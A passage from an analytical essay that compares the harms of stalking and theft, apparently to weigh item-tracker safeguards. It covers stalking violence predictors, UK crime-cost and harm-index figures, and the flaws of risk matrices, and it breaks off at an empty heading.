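Combining risk factors improves prediction. *Violence in stalking situations* (McEwan, Mullen and colleagues, 2009) studied 211 stalkers referred to a community forensic mental health service. The useful predictors depended on the stalker's relationship to the victim. For rejected former partners, they were previous violence, threats and having a job. For other stalkers, they were previous violence, being under 30, and using drugs or alcohol while stalking. Given one violent and one non-violent former partner chosen at random, a model combining these factors would score the violent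 one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For other stalkers, the figure was about 80%.

Predicting serious violence may require a different list of risk factors. Mullen and colleagues mention evidence that very serious or fatal attacks are unrelated to substance abuse or previous convictions. Bendlin and Sheridan describe a study in which serious violence was associated with *not* having a violent history. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a factor that raises the chance of any violence also raises the chance that the violence will be serious.

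In 369 police reports of partner stalking in Western Australia, Bendlin and Sheridan found that severe violence was associated with earlier domestic violence, separation, non-fatal strangulation, jealousy, previous injury, contact over children and the victim's belief that the stalker would harm her. Their sample can't be used to estimate how common severe violence is, because the police research team picked about half of the original reports to balance the levels of severity.

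Formal assessment tools have had mixed results. Coupland, Storey and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Stalking Recidivism Using the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM)*, followed 100 stalking offenders for an average of more than 13 years, and 45 came to police attention for stalking again. A score that added up their risk factors helped predict which ones, but the assessors' overall ratings did not reliably do so. A different tool did better in a study of 230 stalkers reported in The Hospitalist. Most high scorers did not stalk the same victim again, but more than one in three did, compared with fewer than one in ten low scorers. Troy McEwan, who presented the results, stressed that a high score doesn't mean a person will reoffend; "it means you reoffend at a higher base rate."

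### How often stalking gets worse

Victims and police give different accounts of how often stalking escalates. Ralph cites a study in which 75% of victims said the behaviour had worsened over time. MOPAC's *Stalking in London* (2024), a report from the Mayor's policing office, examined 400 police cases and found signs of escalation in about half. In a quarter of those, the victim described an escalation that the police did not.

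Ralph's own data give a much lower figure. They cover 2,006 people who reported stalking to Kent Police between November 2019 and July 2020, each followed for a year. Police recorded further stalking against 324 of them (16%), and the new offence was more serious than the original in only 45 cases. But this measure misses a lot. About 38% of the victims already had the most serious stalking offence on record when the study began following them, so their cases could not move to a higher category. It also depends on victims going back to the police and on officers recognising what they report.

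### How harm was distributed in Kent

The Kent study is valuable because it included every stalking victim the force recorded in that period and then tracked later crimes against them. Ralph scored those crimes with the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which weights each offence by the prison time it would carry, and defined "high harm" as a total of 500 days or more. Within the year, 211 victims (10.5%) suffered high harm.

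The 10.5% is better compared with the figures for severe harm in general than with Rosenfeld's 6%, because it is not a rate of serious violence. A single rape or kidnapping scores more than 500 and passes the threshold, but so would two more records of the most serious stalking offence, which score 252 each and need not involve any assault. The total also includes crimes by people other than the stalker.

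Half of the harm was suffered by 78 people, who made up 3.9% of the whole cohort and 5.2% of the 1,500 who experienced any further crime. Ralph reports the second figure as the percentage of victims. The 78 had an average score of about 3,050, compared with about 120 for everyone else. A quarter of the cohort had no further recorded crime. An average severity for "a stalking case" would therefore describe hardly anyone in the Kent cohort, although multiplying it by the number of cases would still give the right total.

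Ralph suggests that protecting these few victims could halve the total harm. That would require identifying them in advance, which the police did with only limited success. Officers graded 214 victims as high risk, and 42 of them (about 20%) went on to suffer high harm, compared with about 9% of all other victims. But 169 of the 211 high-harm victims had not been graded high risk. Some had no grade because the police had not completed an assessment for 427 people, who were slightly more likely to suffer high harm than victims graded medium. Assessments were missing even more often in London, where the stalking risk assessment was completed in only 7% of the cases that MOPAC examined.

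The strongest predictors in Kent came from police records. Victims with a past harm score of 500 or more were 2.2 times as likely as others to suffer high harm, and those with no previous victimisation were 42% less likely. A domestic abuse marker made little difference, perhaps because 87% of the cases had one.

A statistical model built from such records identified 46% of the high-harm victims in a test sample, but it also wrongly flagged 21% of the other victims. Applied to the whole cohort, it would flag about 470 people, of whom about 97 would suffer high harm, which is again about 20%. Ralph describes the model as 2.3 times more accurate than the police grades. This is too generous, because the model would find more of the high-harm victims mainly by flagging more than twice as many people as the police did. Its overall accuracy was 76%, whereas predicting low harm for everybody would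 have been right 89.5% of the time but identified none of the high-harm victims.

The police may have done better than these figures suggest. If officers protected the people they graded as high risk, some of the apparent false alarms were cases where they prevented harm, but the study had no comparison group to show how many. Either way, the company that designs a tracker's alerts has no access to a victim's police history, so it can't reserve its safeguards for the 4% of cases that account for half the harm. It has to choose them for stalking as a whole.

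## Rating how severe each harm is

An assessor who knows how often stalking happens and how it ends still needs a single severity scale to compare a victim's fear with a stolen bicycle. Assessors mostly rate severity in words, money or days of imprisonment, and the choice can change which harm looks worse.

### Words

The American military standard's severity categories work tolerably for equipment accidents but badly for stalking. Suppose a man follows his former girlfriend for a year without touching her. She sleeps badly, changes her locks and pays $3,000 to move. She has no physical injury and has lost far less than $100,000, so under a literal reading of the table the harm is "negligible", the same rating as a stolen bicycle. If the assessor counts her anxiety as an injury and it keeps her off work for a day, the rating rises to "marginal".

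Each severity label also covers a wide range of harms. The British government estimates that a vehicle theft costs society about 35 times as much as a theft from a business, yet both are "negligible" on the military scale. The standard also puts a death in the same category as a loss above $10 million, although the British government estimates the cost of a homicide at under £4 million, or roughly $5 million.

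According to *Assessing the Severity of Stalking Behaviour*, questionnaires designed specifically for stalking concentrate on fear, duration or frequency and don't measure severity itself. Words help explain a severity rating, but an assessor needs a firmer basis for choosing one.

### Money

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, estimates a unit cost for many offences, meaning the average cost to society of one offence. The latest general set comes from Haslam, Acres and colleagues' *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (2026). Each unit cost has three parts:

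- **Anticipation:** spending on alarms, cameras and guards, plus the cost of running crime insurance.
- **Consequence:** stolen or damaged property, physical and emotional harm, lost work, health care and victim services.
- **Response:** police, courts, prisons and probation.

Insurance payouts don't count, because they only move money from one party to another.

Physical and emotional harm is the hardest part to price. Haslam and colleagues use this formula for each type of harm:

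Cost = chance of suffering it × share of quality of life lost × duration in years × £70,000

The £70,000 is the Treasury's value for one year of life in full health. Fear reduces a victim's quality of life by 3% for 1.25 years, so it costs 0.03 × 1.25 × £70,000, or about £2,620. A broken bone reduces it by 10.3%, but only for six weeks, and costs £830. Anxiety or panic attacks after a violent crime reduce it by 13.3% for three years and cost £27,520, after a small discount for the later years. Death reduces it by 100% for an average of 42.2 years, which comes to £2,247,260 after discounting. These are the costs for a victim who suffers the harm. To get the average for an offence, Haslam and colleagues multiply each cost by the share of victims who suffer that harm and add up the results.

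The Home Office published these unit costs in *Economic and social cost of crime* on 27 May 2026 and issued amended ones the same day.

| Offence | Original unit cost | Amended unit cost | Physical and emotional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | £3,346,680 | £3,832,980 | £2,247,260 |
| Violence with injury | £15,720 | £15,880 | £9,060 |
| Violence without injury | £7,150 | £6,850 | £3,850 |
| Theft from the person | £1,590 | £1,840 | £440 |
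| Theft of a vehicle | £20,330 | £19,510 | £590 |
| Commercial theft | £570 | £550 | £0 |

The amended figures are the ones to use, and their components add up to the published totals. They are in 2019–20 prices, so they understate costs in today's money, but an assessor can still compare them with one another.

The changes come from new estimates of police costs. The original figures used records of police activity from 2006–07, while the amended ones use a survey of officers from February 2023. This raised the police cost of a homicide from £11,710 to £498,020, and that of a theft from the person from £40 to £310. The homicide figure is still uncertain because the survey lasted only one week and didn't record how many homicides officers were working on. According to the Home Office's *Police costs methodology* (2025), the cost per homicide was below about £331,000 in a quarter of forces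 and above about £912,000 in another quarter.

A unit cost also covers more than severity, which concerns only the people who suffer the harm. Police, courts and prisons make up 29% of the amended homicide figure. An assessor who wants severity alone should use the consequence costs, which are about £2.64 million for a homicide and £1,100 for a theft from the person.

The unit cost needs another adjustment for trackers, because they mostly help after a theft has happened. Haslam and colleagues don't subtract the value of recovered property, so the unit cost measures what society saves by preventing a theft. Recovering the property saves less. In an average theft from the person, the stolen property accounts for £340 of the £1,840 cost. A tag that brings back a handbag restores at most that value and doesn't undo the victim's fright or recover the police time. For a vehicle, recovery can restore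 up to £13,480 of the £19,510.

The averages may not fit tagged items well, since people probably tag their more valuable belongings. They also don't include bicycle theft, for which the nearest substitute may be theft from a vehicle, at £1,450.

The unit costs include unreported offences, so an assessor who starts from police records must first scale up the count to account for them. For theft from the person, Haslam and colleagues estimate that 3.43 offences occur for each one the police record.

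### Pricing stalking

The Home Office table has no line for stalking. The line for violence without injury would be a rough substitute, because stalking lasts longer and can force victims to rearrange their lives. Ralph reviews research in which victims developed depression and post-traumatic stress, moved home, changed jobs or stopped working. In one study, 28% of victims lost more than $1,000 in income, and 5% lost more than $5,000.

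An assessor can build a figure for stalking from the Home Office's components. In the example below, the percentages, hours off work and moving costs are invented. The costs of fear, depression and anxiety are the Home Office's values for "semi-violent" crimes, a group that includes robbery and violence without injury.

- Fear: 80% of victims × £2,620 = £2,100.
- Depression: 20% × £5,920 = £1,180.
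- Anxiety or panic attacks: 30% × £14,660 = £4,400.
- Time off work: an average of 20 hours × £21 = £420.
- Moving home: 10% × £3,000 = £300.

The total is about £8,400 per victim, between seven and eight times the consequence cost of a theft from the person. It excludes assaults and killings, which an assessor should cost separately. It also excludes medical treatment and the work victims do less well because of anxiety, so it is probably an underestimate, given the percentages assumed.

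The estimate for stalking depends heavily on how long the victim's distress lasts. The Home Office assumes that anxiety lasts two months after a non-violent crime such as burglary, 19 months after a semi-violent one and three years after a violent one. The total falls to about £3,600 with the non-violent durations for anxiety and depression, and rises to about £13,100 with the violent ones. British police classify stalking as a violent crime even when the stalker never touches the victim, but that classification isn't evidence of how long anxiety lasts. A study measuring stalking victims' anxiety over several years would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the moving costs.

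Fear raises a similar problem. The £2,620 figure is based on 15 months of fear, which may be too long for the many episodes that end within two weeks. It looks too short for the longer ones, since Ralph cites a review of 175 studies in which stalking lasted 22 months on average. But an annual survey would count someone stalked for 22 months at least twice, so an assessor who included all 22 months of fear each time would count some of it twice.

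Haslam and colleagues leave out some costs for both harms. They don't count the fear that family members feel, which matters when a stalker watches a house where children live, or many everyday precautions, such as taking a taxi home to avoid being attacked. For theft, their estimate of lost work covers only the effects of physical and emotional harm. The unit cost therefore excludes the income a carpenter loses when they can't work for a week because someone stole their tools.

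### Days in prison

The index that Ralph used in Kent takes its weights from the starting points in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, as Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud explain in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016). A starting point is the sentence for someone with no previous convictions, before the judge considers anything that makes the particular crime more or less serious than usual. Murder has a starting point of 15 years, so its weight is 5,475 days. If the starting point is a fine, the weight is the number of days it would take to earn that amount at the minimum wage.

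Sherman and colleagues chose the guidelines partly because Parliament had delegated the job of writing them, which gives the weights some democratic authority. The guidelines also provide consistent weights, and police forces can use them for free.

| Offence | Weight in days | Equivalent in thefts from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 5,475 | 274 |
| Stalking involving serious alarm or distress | 252 | 12.6 |
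| Stalking involving fear of violence | 84 | 4.2 |
| Theft from the person | 20 | 1 |
| Theft of a vehicle | 20 | 1 |
| Stalking, basic offence | 10 | 0.5 |
| Shop theft and other minor theft | 2 | 0.1 |

The stalking weights are the ones Ralph used, and the others come from the 2016 paper. The index's maintainers updated it in February 2026, so anyone using it now should check the current list.

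Stalking has its own weights here, which is an advantage over the Home Office table. In Kent, half of the cases entered the study as the basic offence, 12% as stalking with fear of violence and 38% as the most serious offence. The average weight was therefore about 111 days, or five to six thefts from the person. This is close to the seven or eight in the money example, though the agreement is partly luck because the percentages in that example were invented. An individual case can be far from the average. The basic offence counts for half as much as a theft from the person, so a victim's harm score may depend on which of the three offences an officer records.

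The main weakness of the index is that sentences reflect blame as well as harm. Sherman and colleagues wanted a measure of harm independent of culpability. Starting points remove the effect of an offender's criminal record, but not the blame built into the offence itself. Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, lists the index's weights for several offences that all end in a death. Murder is weighted at 5,475 days, causing death by dangerous driving at 1,095, and causing death by careless driving at 3.

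Sentences can also miss differences in harm. Stealing a wallet and stealing a car both count for 20 days, although the car theft costs more than ten times as much. The lowest weights are partly a convention. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* explains that offences punished with a fine score 1, 2 or 3 points. When the minimum wage rose, the index's keepers considered recalculating these scores, but the highest fine would have scored close to a community order, which is a more serious penalty. They kept the old scores so that the two penalties remained distinct and police forces didn't have to rework their databases.

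The index understates how much worse the most severe crimes are, because prison terms can only be so long. One homicide equals about 2,080 thefts from the person in amended unit costs, but only 274 on the index. To match the cost ratio with theft still at 20 days, the starting sentence for murder would have to be about 114 years.

The Office for National Statistics bases its Crime Severity Score on the sentences that courts actually pass, but this doesn't settle how severe each harm is. The score is meant to reflect likely demand on the police as well as harm to society. Ashby compared the two scales using a single combined weight for stalking.

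| Offence | Cambridge index | Crime Severity Score |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 5,475 | 7,979 |
| Stalking | 42 | 51 |
| Assault with injury | 19 | 184 |

Stalking is more than twice as severe as an assault with injury on the Cambridge index, but the assault is more than three times as severe as stalking on the Crime Severity Score. Actual sentences also depend on the offender's record. Persistent offenders commit a large share of some offences, including shoplifting, which raises the average sentence without making any one theft worse for the shop. Ashby found no reason to prefer either scale.

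Money is the better main scale for comparing stalking with theft because an assessor can see and change each assumption. The index is a useful check, particularly for someone who suspects that the invented percentages in a money estimate are determining the result.

### Why police spending is no substitute

Police spending per offence is a poor measure of severity, even though forces could be expected to put more work into worse crimes. In 2022–23, according to the Home Office, the police response cost an average of £290 per recorded stalking or harassment offence, £880 per theft from the person and £150 per bicycle theft. A scale based on these figures would rate theft from the person as about three times as severe as stalking or harassment.

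The gap is probably more than survey noise. The middle half of forces spent between £230 and £400 on each stalking or harassment offence, and between £770 and £1,720 on each theft from the person. But the figures measure officers' time, and the stalking category is very broad. The 35 forces in the survey spent about £166 million on 564,955 stalking and harassment offences, and £33 million on 37,917 thefts from the person. Most of the stalking and harassment offences can't have been stalking, because police across all of England and Wales recorded only 129,076 stalking offences the following year.

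Low spending can also be a sign of neglect. Only 5% of the Kent stalking cases led to a charge, and 93% ended with no further action, most often because the victim did not support a prosecution or withdrew support. If officers did little about a serious case, a scale based on spending would rate it mild, and a force could then use that rating to justify why it should keep doing little.

### One average, many outcomes

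Haslam and colleagues present their unit costs as averages, and Ashby points out that both sentencing scales treat every offence in a category as equally serious. This hides how much the harm of stalking varies between victims. At the Home Office values for violent crime, the harm is £2,620 for a victim who is frightened and then recovers, about £40,300 for one who also develops depression and lasting anxiety, and £2.2 million for one who is killed. An average of £8,400 is more than three times the first figure and far below the other two.

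An average can also depend heavily on a single case. Among the 45 Kent victims whose stalking escalated, the average harm score over the following year was 1,049 days, but the median was only 286. One victim scored 17,790 days, which was 38% of the group's total. Without that person, the average would have been about 670. A slightly different sample could therefore have produced a very different average severity, even though the typical case would have been much the same.

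Harm from domestic abuse is also concentrated in a few cases. Sherman and colleagues cite a study of about 25,000 couples who came to police attention in Suffolk over six years, in which 1.77% of couples accounted for 80% of the harm.

It is better to divide stalking cases by their worst outcome, with separate rows for no assault, minor assault, serious violence and death. Each row gets its own frequency and severity, and each victim goes in only one row so that nobody's harm is counted twice. Theft needs fewer rows, but an assessor should still separate a stolen handbag from a stolen van full of tools, and add a row for the rare theft in which the owner goes after the thief and gets hurt.

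## Combining frequency and severity, and the errors this introduces

The assessor has to combine each row's frequency and severity ratings into a single priority. Matrix designers choose a colour for each cell, multiply the two scores, or add them. Any of these methods can misrank harms, and the errors can be worst when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe, as with theft and stalking.

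### Choosing a colour for each cell

The military standard assigns a priority directly to each cell. This lets its designers give deaths more weight than multiplication would, but users can't tell whether a rating reflects the size of a harm or the designers' attitude to it. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that colours are meaningless unless they come from the person who has to make the decision.

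Several cells share each colour, so organisations often add a score to separate them. Wall describes a US Army grid that gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and severity a weight of 0.6. A catastrophe that "almost never" happens scores 2.8, and an "almost certain" but negligible harm scores 2.6. If the weights were swapped, the catastrophe would score 2.2 and the negligible harm 3.4. The ranking therefore depends on the weights, and Wall found no justification for them.

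Wall also describes the Army's scores as products, but the numbers in the cells are weighted sums. Weighting two scores before multiplying them can't change the order of the cells, because weights of 0.4 and 0.6 multiply every product by 0.24.

### Multiplying the scores

Many organisations number the categories on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers for each cell. According to *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, a paper on workplace safety, standards committees have used these products to sort cells into bands of similar risk. The grid below comes from a draft security standard for industrial control systems, which Braband (2016) criticised in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*.

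| Frequency | Trivial (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Critical (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Likely (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Certain (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

If an assessor rates killings by stalkers as rare but catastrophic, they score 1 × 5 = 5, the same as bicycle theft rated as constant but minor (5 × 1 = 5). This tie results only from numbering both axes from 1 to 5, and would appear regardless of how much harm each actually causes.

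The draft standard also treated a score of 4 as tolerable, without explanation, and divided each score by 4 to decide how much protection a system needed. A score of 8 led to security level 1, and a score of 9 led to level 2.

Ordinal scores show only an order, so any other numbers in the same order would be just as valid. Suppose harm A has a frequency of 2 and a severity of 4, while harm B scores 3 on both. The products are 8 and 9, so B comes first. If the severity categories are renumbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10, their order stays the same, but A now scores 12 and B still scores 9, so A comes first. Braband asks what the calculation would mean if the categories had letters instead of numbers, since nobody would try to multiply letters.

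Even the choice of whether high or low numbers mean high risk can change the ranking. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, summarises research by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, who reviewed 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated matrices. High numbers meant high risk in 25 of the papers, and low numbers did in the other five.

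Multiplying frequency and severity scores can rank the same harms differently depending on whether 5 or 1 is the worst score. Suppose one harm is a rare catastrophe and another is in the middle category on both axes. The middling harm scores 3 × 3 = 9 on either scale. If 5 is the worst score, the catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the middling harm has priority. If 1 is the worst score, the catastrophe scores 5 × 1 = 5, but it has priority because lower products are now worse.

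### Adding scores on a logarithmic scale

Adding scores can work if the categories are logarithmic, meaning that each one is a fixed number of times larger than the one below. The reason is a basic property of logarithms:

log(frequency × severity) = log(frequency) + log(severity)

If every step on both axes is tenfold, adding the category numbers gives the approximate order of magnitude of the expected harm. A rare catastrophe (1 + 5) and a constant nuisance (5 + 1) still tie, but now their expected harms are similar, because the catastrophe is about 10,000 times as severe and the nuisance about 10,000 times as frequent.

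Multiplying the category numbers would still be a mistake. The rare catastrophe has a sum of 6 and a product of 5, while a harm with a frequency of 2 and a severity of 3 has a sum of 5 and a product of 6. On these tenfold scales, the catastrophe's expected harm is about ten times as large, so adding ranks the two harms correctly and multiplying reverses them. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends a grid with added scores but says that multiplying would give the same practical priorities, which is not true for this pair.

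The steps on the two scales also have to match. If frequency rises tenfold per category and severity only fivefold, a step in severity should count for about 0.7 of a step in frequency. The 1993 military numbers don't allow this kind of addition, because the "remote" row is far wider than the two above it. The UK's National Risk Register is only partly suitable. In the version studied in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), the likelihood bands rose in fivefold steps, but the impact scale was ordinal.

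Rounding also causes errors, even when the steps match. With tenfold categories, two harms with the same total can differ in size by a factor of nearly 100, and a harm can be nearly ten times as large as another whose total is one point higher. If the totals differ by two or more, the harm with the higher total is always larger. Logarithmic scores can therefore separate large problems from small ones, but they can't reliably rank problems of similar size.

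Krisper explains that car manufacturers following the ISO 26262 safety standard score a hazard for severity, exposure and how well the driver could control it, then add the scores to determine how strict the development process must be. One exposure category covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those an average driver meets at least monthly. Neither clearly covers something that happens eight times a year. Krisper writes that lowering one borderline score can halve the development effort, which gives manufacturers an obvious reason to prefer the lower category.

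### Which colourings are consistent?

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined when the colours on a matrix can agree with frequency multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the three conditions that Cox used:

- **Weak consistency:** every harm in a high cell is larger than every harm in a low cell.
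- **Betweenness:** a harm that grows in both frequency and severity can't jump from low to high without passing through a medium cell.
- **Consistent colouring:** harms of equal size get the same colour. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox required it only for the high and low cells.

Consistent colouring fails in the middle of the grid because harms of equal size lie on a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight. A high cell also can't share an edge with a low one. The curve of equal harm through the middle of that edge would slope downwards, so part of the low cell would lie above it and part of the high cell below it. Some harms rated low would then be larger than some rated high.

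The three conditions together leave designers very little choice. Every cell in the rarest row and the mildest column must be low, and no cell in the next row or column can be high. With three colours, a 3 by 3 grid has only one possible pattern, with five low cells, three medium cells and one high cell in the corner where both ratings are highest. A 4 by 4 grid also has only one, with seven low cells, five medium and four high.

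This means that a killing by a stalker would have to be rated low if it fell in the rarest row. This seemingly callous result follows from assuming that both axes start at zero. The rarest row then includes catastrophes so unlikely that their expected harm is almost zero, and they share a cell with more likely ones. If the row had a minimum frequency, such as one in a million, the whole row would no longer have to be rated low for this reason. An assessor who has to rate rare deaths should therefore set a minimum frequency for the bottom row or, better, estimate the frequency of those deaths directly.

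The military grids break some of these rules. In the 1993 version that Krisper reproduces, an "improbable", "critical" hazard is Low, while a "remote", "catastrophic" one is High. Those cells touch at a corner, so a small increase in both frequency and severity could take a hazard from the lowest rating to the highest. The current grid rates those two cells Medium and Serious, which removes that jump. It still rates "improbable" catastrophes Medium, so it doesn't follow Cox's pattern either.

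### Very different harms with the same rating

Range compression means giving the same rating to risks that differ greatly in size. In one grid described by JPT, every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic". A $20 million accident would therefore get the same severity rating as one 2,500 times as large, such as the Macondo oil well blowout, which cost BP roughly $50 billion. Wolters Kluwer, a professional publisher, makes a similar complaint about ICAO's aviation table, which puts one or two deaths in the same category as mass casualties.

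Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A simple grid shows why. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each axis is divided at 0.5. Harms below 0.5 on both axes are rated low, harms above 0.5 on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium.

| Rating | Smallest possible expected harm | Largest possible expected harm |
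|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.25 | 1 |

The medium range overlaps both the low and high ranges, so the ratings guarantee the right order for two harms only when one is rated low and the other high. If harms are spread evenly over the grid, this is the case for one pair in eight. The assessor may still order the other pairs correctly by guessing.

More categories can reduce the problem. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says each axis typically has three to eight categories. But narrower categories need better data, since an assessor who can't tell 2% from 5% gains little from a boundary at 3%.

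Range compression also makes a rating depend on how finely the assessor divides a hazard. Suppose a hazard has a 2% chance of causing a "marginal" injury. It counts as "probable" by the 1993 example numbers and Serious on the current military grid. If an engineer lists it as five hazards with a 0.4% chance each, every one is "occasional" and Medium. The total risk hasn't changed, but a programme manager can now accept it without asking anyone more senior.

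*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that the international standard for risk assessment acknowledges that users can't add up several low risks to make a medium one. This is a serious limitation when an assessor divides stalking into rows by worst outcome, because each row looks rarer than stalking as a whole and the matrix provides no way to combine them. In a calculation, the same division doesn't distort the total, because the assessor can add up the expected harms at the end.

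### Smaller harms rated above larger ones

Ranking reversal is a worse error because it gives the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated on the 1993 military grid. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week.

- Small spills: 5 per hour × 24 hours × 7 days = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds a week.
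- Large spill: 10 pounds a week.

Both leaks would arguably be "frequent". The first leak rates Medium because a one-ounce spill is "negligible", and the second rates High because a ten-pound spill is "marginal" or even "critical". The second leak therefore gets priority, although the first loses more than five times as much fuel.

The reversal happens because the top frequency row has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. It also depends on what the engineer treats as one event. If the engineer recorded the small spills as a single weekly loss of 52.5 pounds, that leak would be at least as severe as the other. A police force has the same choice with theft, because it could rate each small shop theft separately or a year of thefts by the same gang as one harm. Owners and shopkeepers can therefore fairly object to any matrix that rates thousands of small losses one at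 a time.

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that the boundaries between categories can change a ranking too, and that a small change in the width of the categories could lead to a large change in priorities. In an invented example that uses multiplied scores, Harm A happens 6 times a year and costs £6 each time, or £36 in total. Harm B happens 4 times a year and costs £20 each time, or £80 in total.

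| Upper limits of the categories | Score for A | Score for B | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 4 = 12 | B |
| 1, 5, 25, 125 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 | A |

Both sets of boundaries look reasonable, and there is no established rule for choosing between them. An assessor who has already decided which harm should rank higher can pick the boundaries that produce that result. Publishing the boundaries before anyone rates the harms would make this harder.

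### When frequent harms are mild and rare harms are severe

Cox showed that risk matrix ratings can be worse than random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent harms tend to be less severe. This is the most important result for stalking and theft.

Use the 2 by 2 grid from before, with both axes divided at 0.5, and suppose that every harm lies on this line:

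frequency = 0.75 − severity

The table gives six harms on the line.

| Severity | Frequency | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Both harms rated low have a higher expected harm than all four rated medium, and the same is true along the whole line. A harm on this line is rated low if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5, which also puts its frequency between 0.25 and 0.5. The expected harm is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 at either end of that range and higher in between, peaking at about 0.141. All the medium harms lie outside the range, where the expected harm is below 0.125.

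So whenever two of these harms have different ratings, the matrix puts them in the wrong order. If severities are spread evenly along the line, four pairs in nine have different ratings and the other five tie. An assessor who tossed a coin to order each tied pair would get about 28% of all pairs right, compared with 50% from ignoring the matrix and tossing a coin for every pair.

The error comes from treating one high rating as more important than two middling ones. When the sum of frequency and severity is fixed, their product is largest when they are equal, so the largest harms with that sum are the ones with two middling ratings, which the matrix rates low.

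A negative correlation between frequency and severity doesn't always cause this. If the line is frequency = 1.25 − severity, the harms in the middle are above 0.5 on both axes, so they are rated high. The harms towards the ends are rated medium, and their risks really are smaller, so every pair with different ratings is in the right order. The danger depends on where the harms lie relative to the boundaries, and an assessor can't know that without at least rough numbers.

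Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 and rating severity from 10 to 100,000. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every more common infection was less severe. The matrix performed much better than in Cox's example, since the two infections in the medium cells had expected harms of 40 and 90, while the largest in the low cells was 3. Range compression was still severe, because expected harms in the low cells ranged from about 0.003 to 3.

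Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after generating four extra points from a curve fitted to the data. Two of those points, with expected harms of 0.21 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real infection with an expected harm of 3 was rated low. The reversal is possible with realistic figures, but it didn't occur among the real infections, probably in part because the categories were logarithmic.

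The calculation also relied on judgements about severity. Epstein-Barr virus, which can cause glandular fever, had 900 times the expected harm of HIV in this calculation because it was 900,000 times as common in donors, while HIV was scored as only 1,000 times as severe. If the severity scores were wrong, a grid could reproduce that ranking perfectly and still be a poor guide to policy.

Theft and stalking fit the same pattern, with many petty thefts at one end and a few killings at the other. The harm most at risk of being overlooked is in the middle. It might be stalking that causes months of fear but no assault, which is rarer than petty theft and less severe than a killing. Owners emphasize theft and victims' advocates emphasize killings, so the middle can get too little attention in the debate as well as on the matrix. The remedy is to compare the rows using actual numbers, including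 available data on the costs and counts of crimes.

### The case for using a matrix anyway

Talbot, who helped develop software for building matrices, accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks Cox expects too much of a simple tool. A matrix can keep a meeting on track, and the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also argues that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of risks, and that it hardly matters whether something is third or fourth on a list of ten urgent problems.

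That last point is reasonable for an organisation with dozens of hazards and a manager who will deal with all of the worst ones. It is much weaker for trackers, where the main task is to decide which of two harms deserves more weight. The claim that no tool does better is also too strong. Given reasonable estimates of frequency and severity, multiplying them can rank any two harms whose products differ by more than the uncertainty.

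Talbot's example of a leaking pipe in a staff kitchen makes a better case. The assessors first call a slip "unlikely". Then they check the incident records, find more than seven cases in ten years, and raise the rating from very low to low. The discussion was useful because it made them look at the evidence. But as Talbot points out, mending the pipe probably costs so little that the decision shouldn't depend on the rating.

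Wall argues that scarce data, the most common reason given for using a matrix, also make its ratings worse, because people are poor at judging probabilities and interpret words such as "likely" differently. The experts who fill in a matrix could instead help to build a numerical model. In Wall's earthquake example, geologists estimate how often earthquakes happen and how strong they are, engineers estimate the damage, and a simulation combines these estimates into a range of costs. A model for stalking would use ranges for the number of victims and the share who suffer each outcome. Those ranges would be wide, but they would make the uncertainty visible.

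Vatanpour and colleagues take a position between Talbot and Wall. They would keep matrices, especially for organisations with many different hazards, but use the results only to inform decisions. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* likewise says it is preferable to treat red and green cells as aids to a decision, not fixed rules. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise users to consider first whether the more frequent harms are likely to be milder. They describe a scheme for drinking water in Alberta, Canada, in which assessors assign numbers to frequency and consequence and use the product to place each risk on the grid.

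I think a matrix is worth using to list the harms and find out where people disagree, including over definitions. The final comparison between stalking and theft should use numbers.

### Whether people understand matrices

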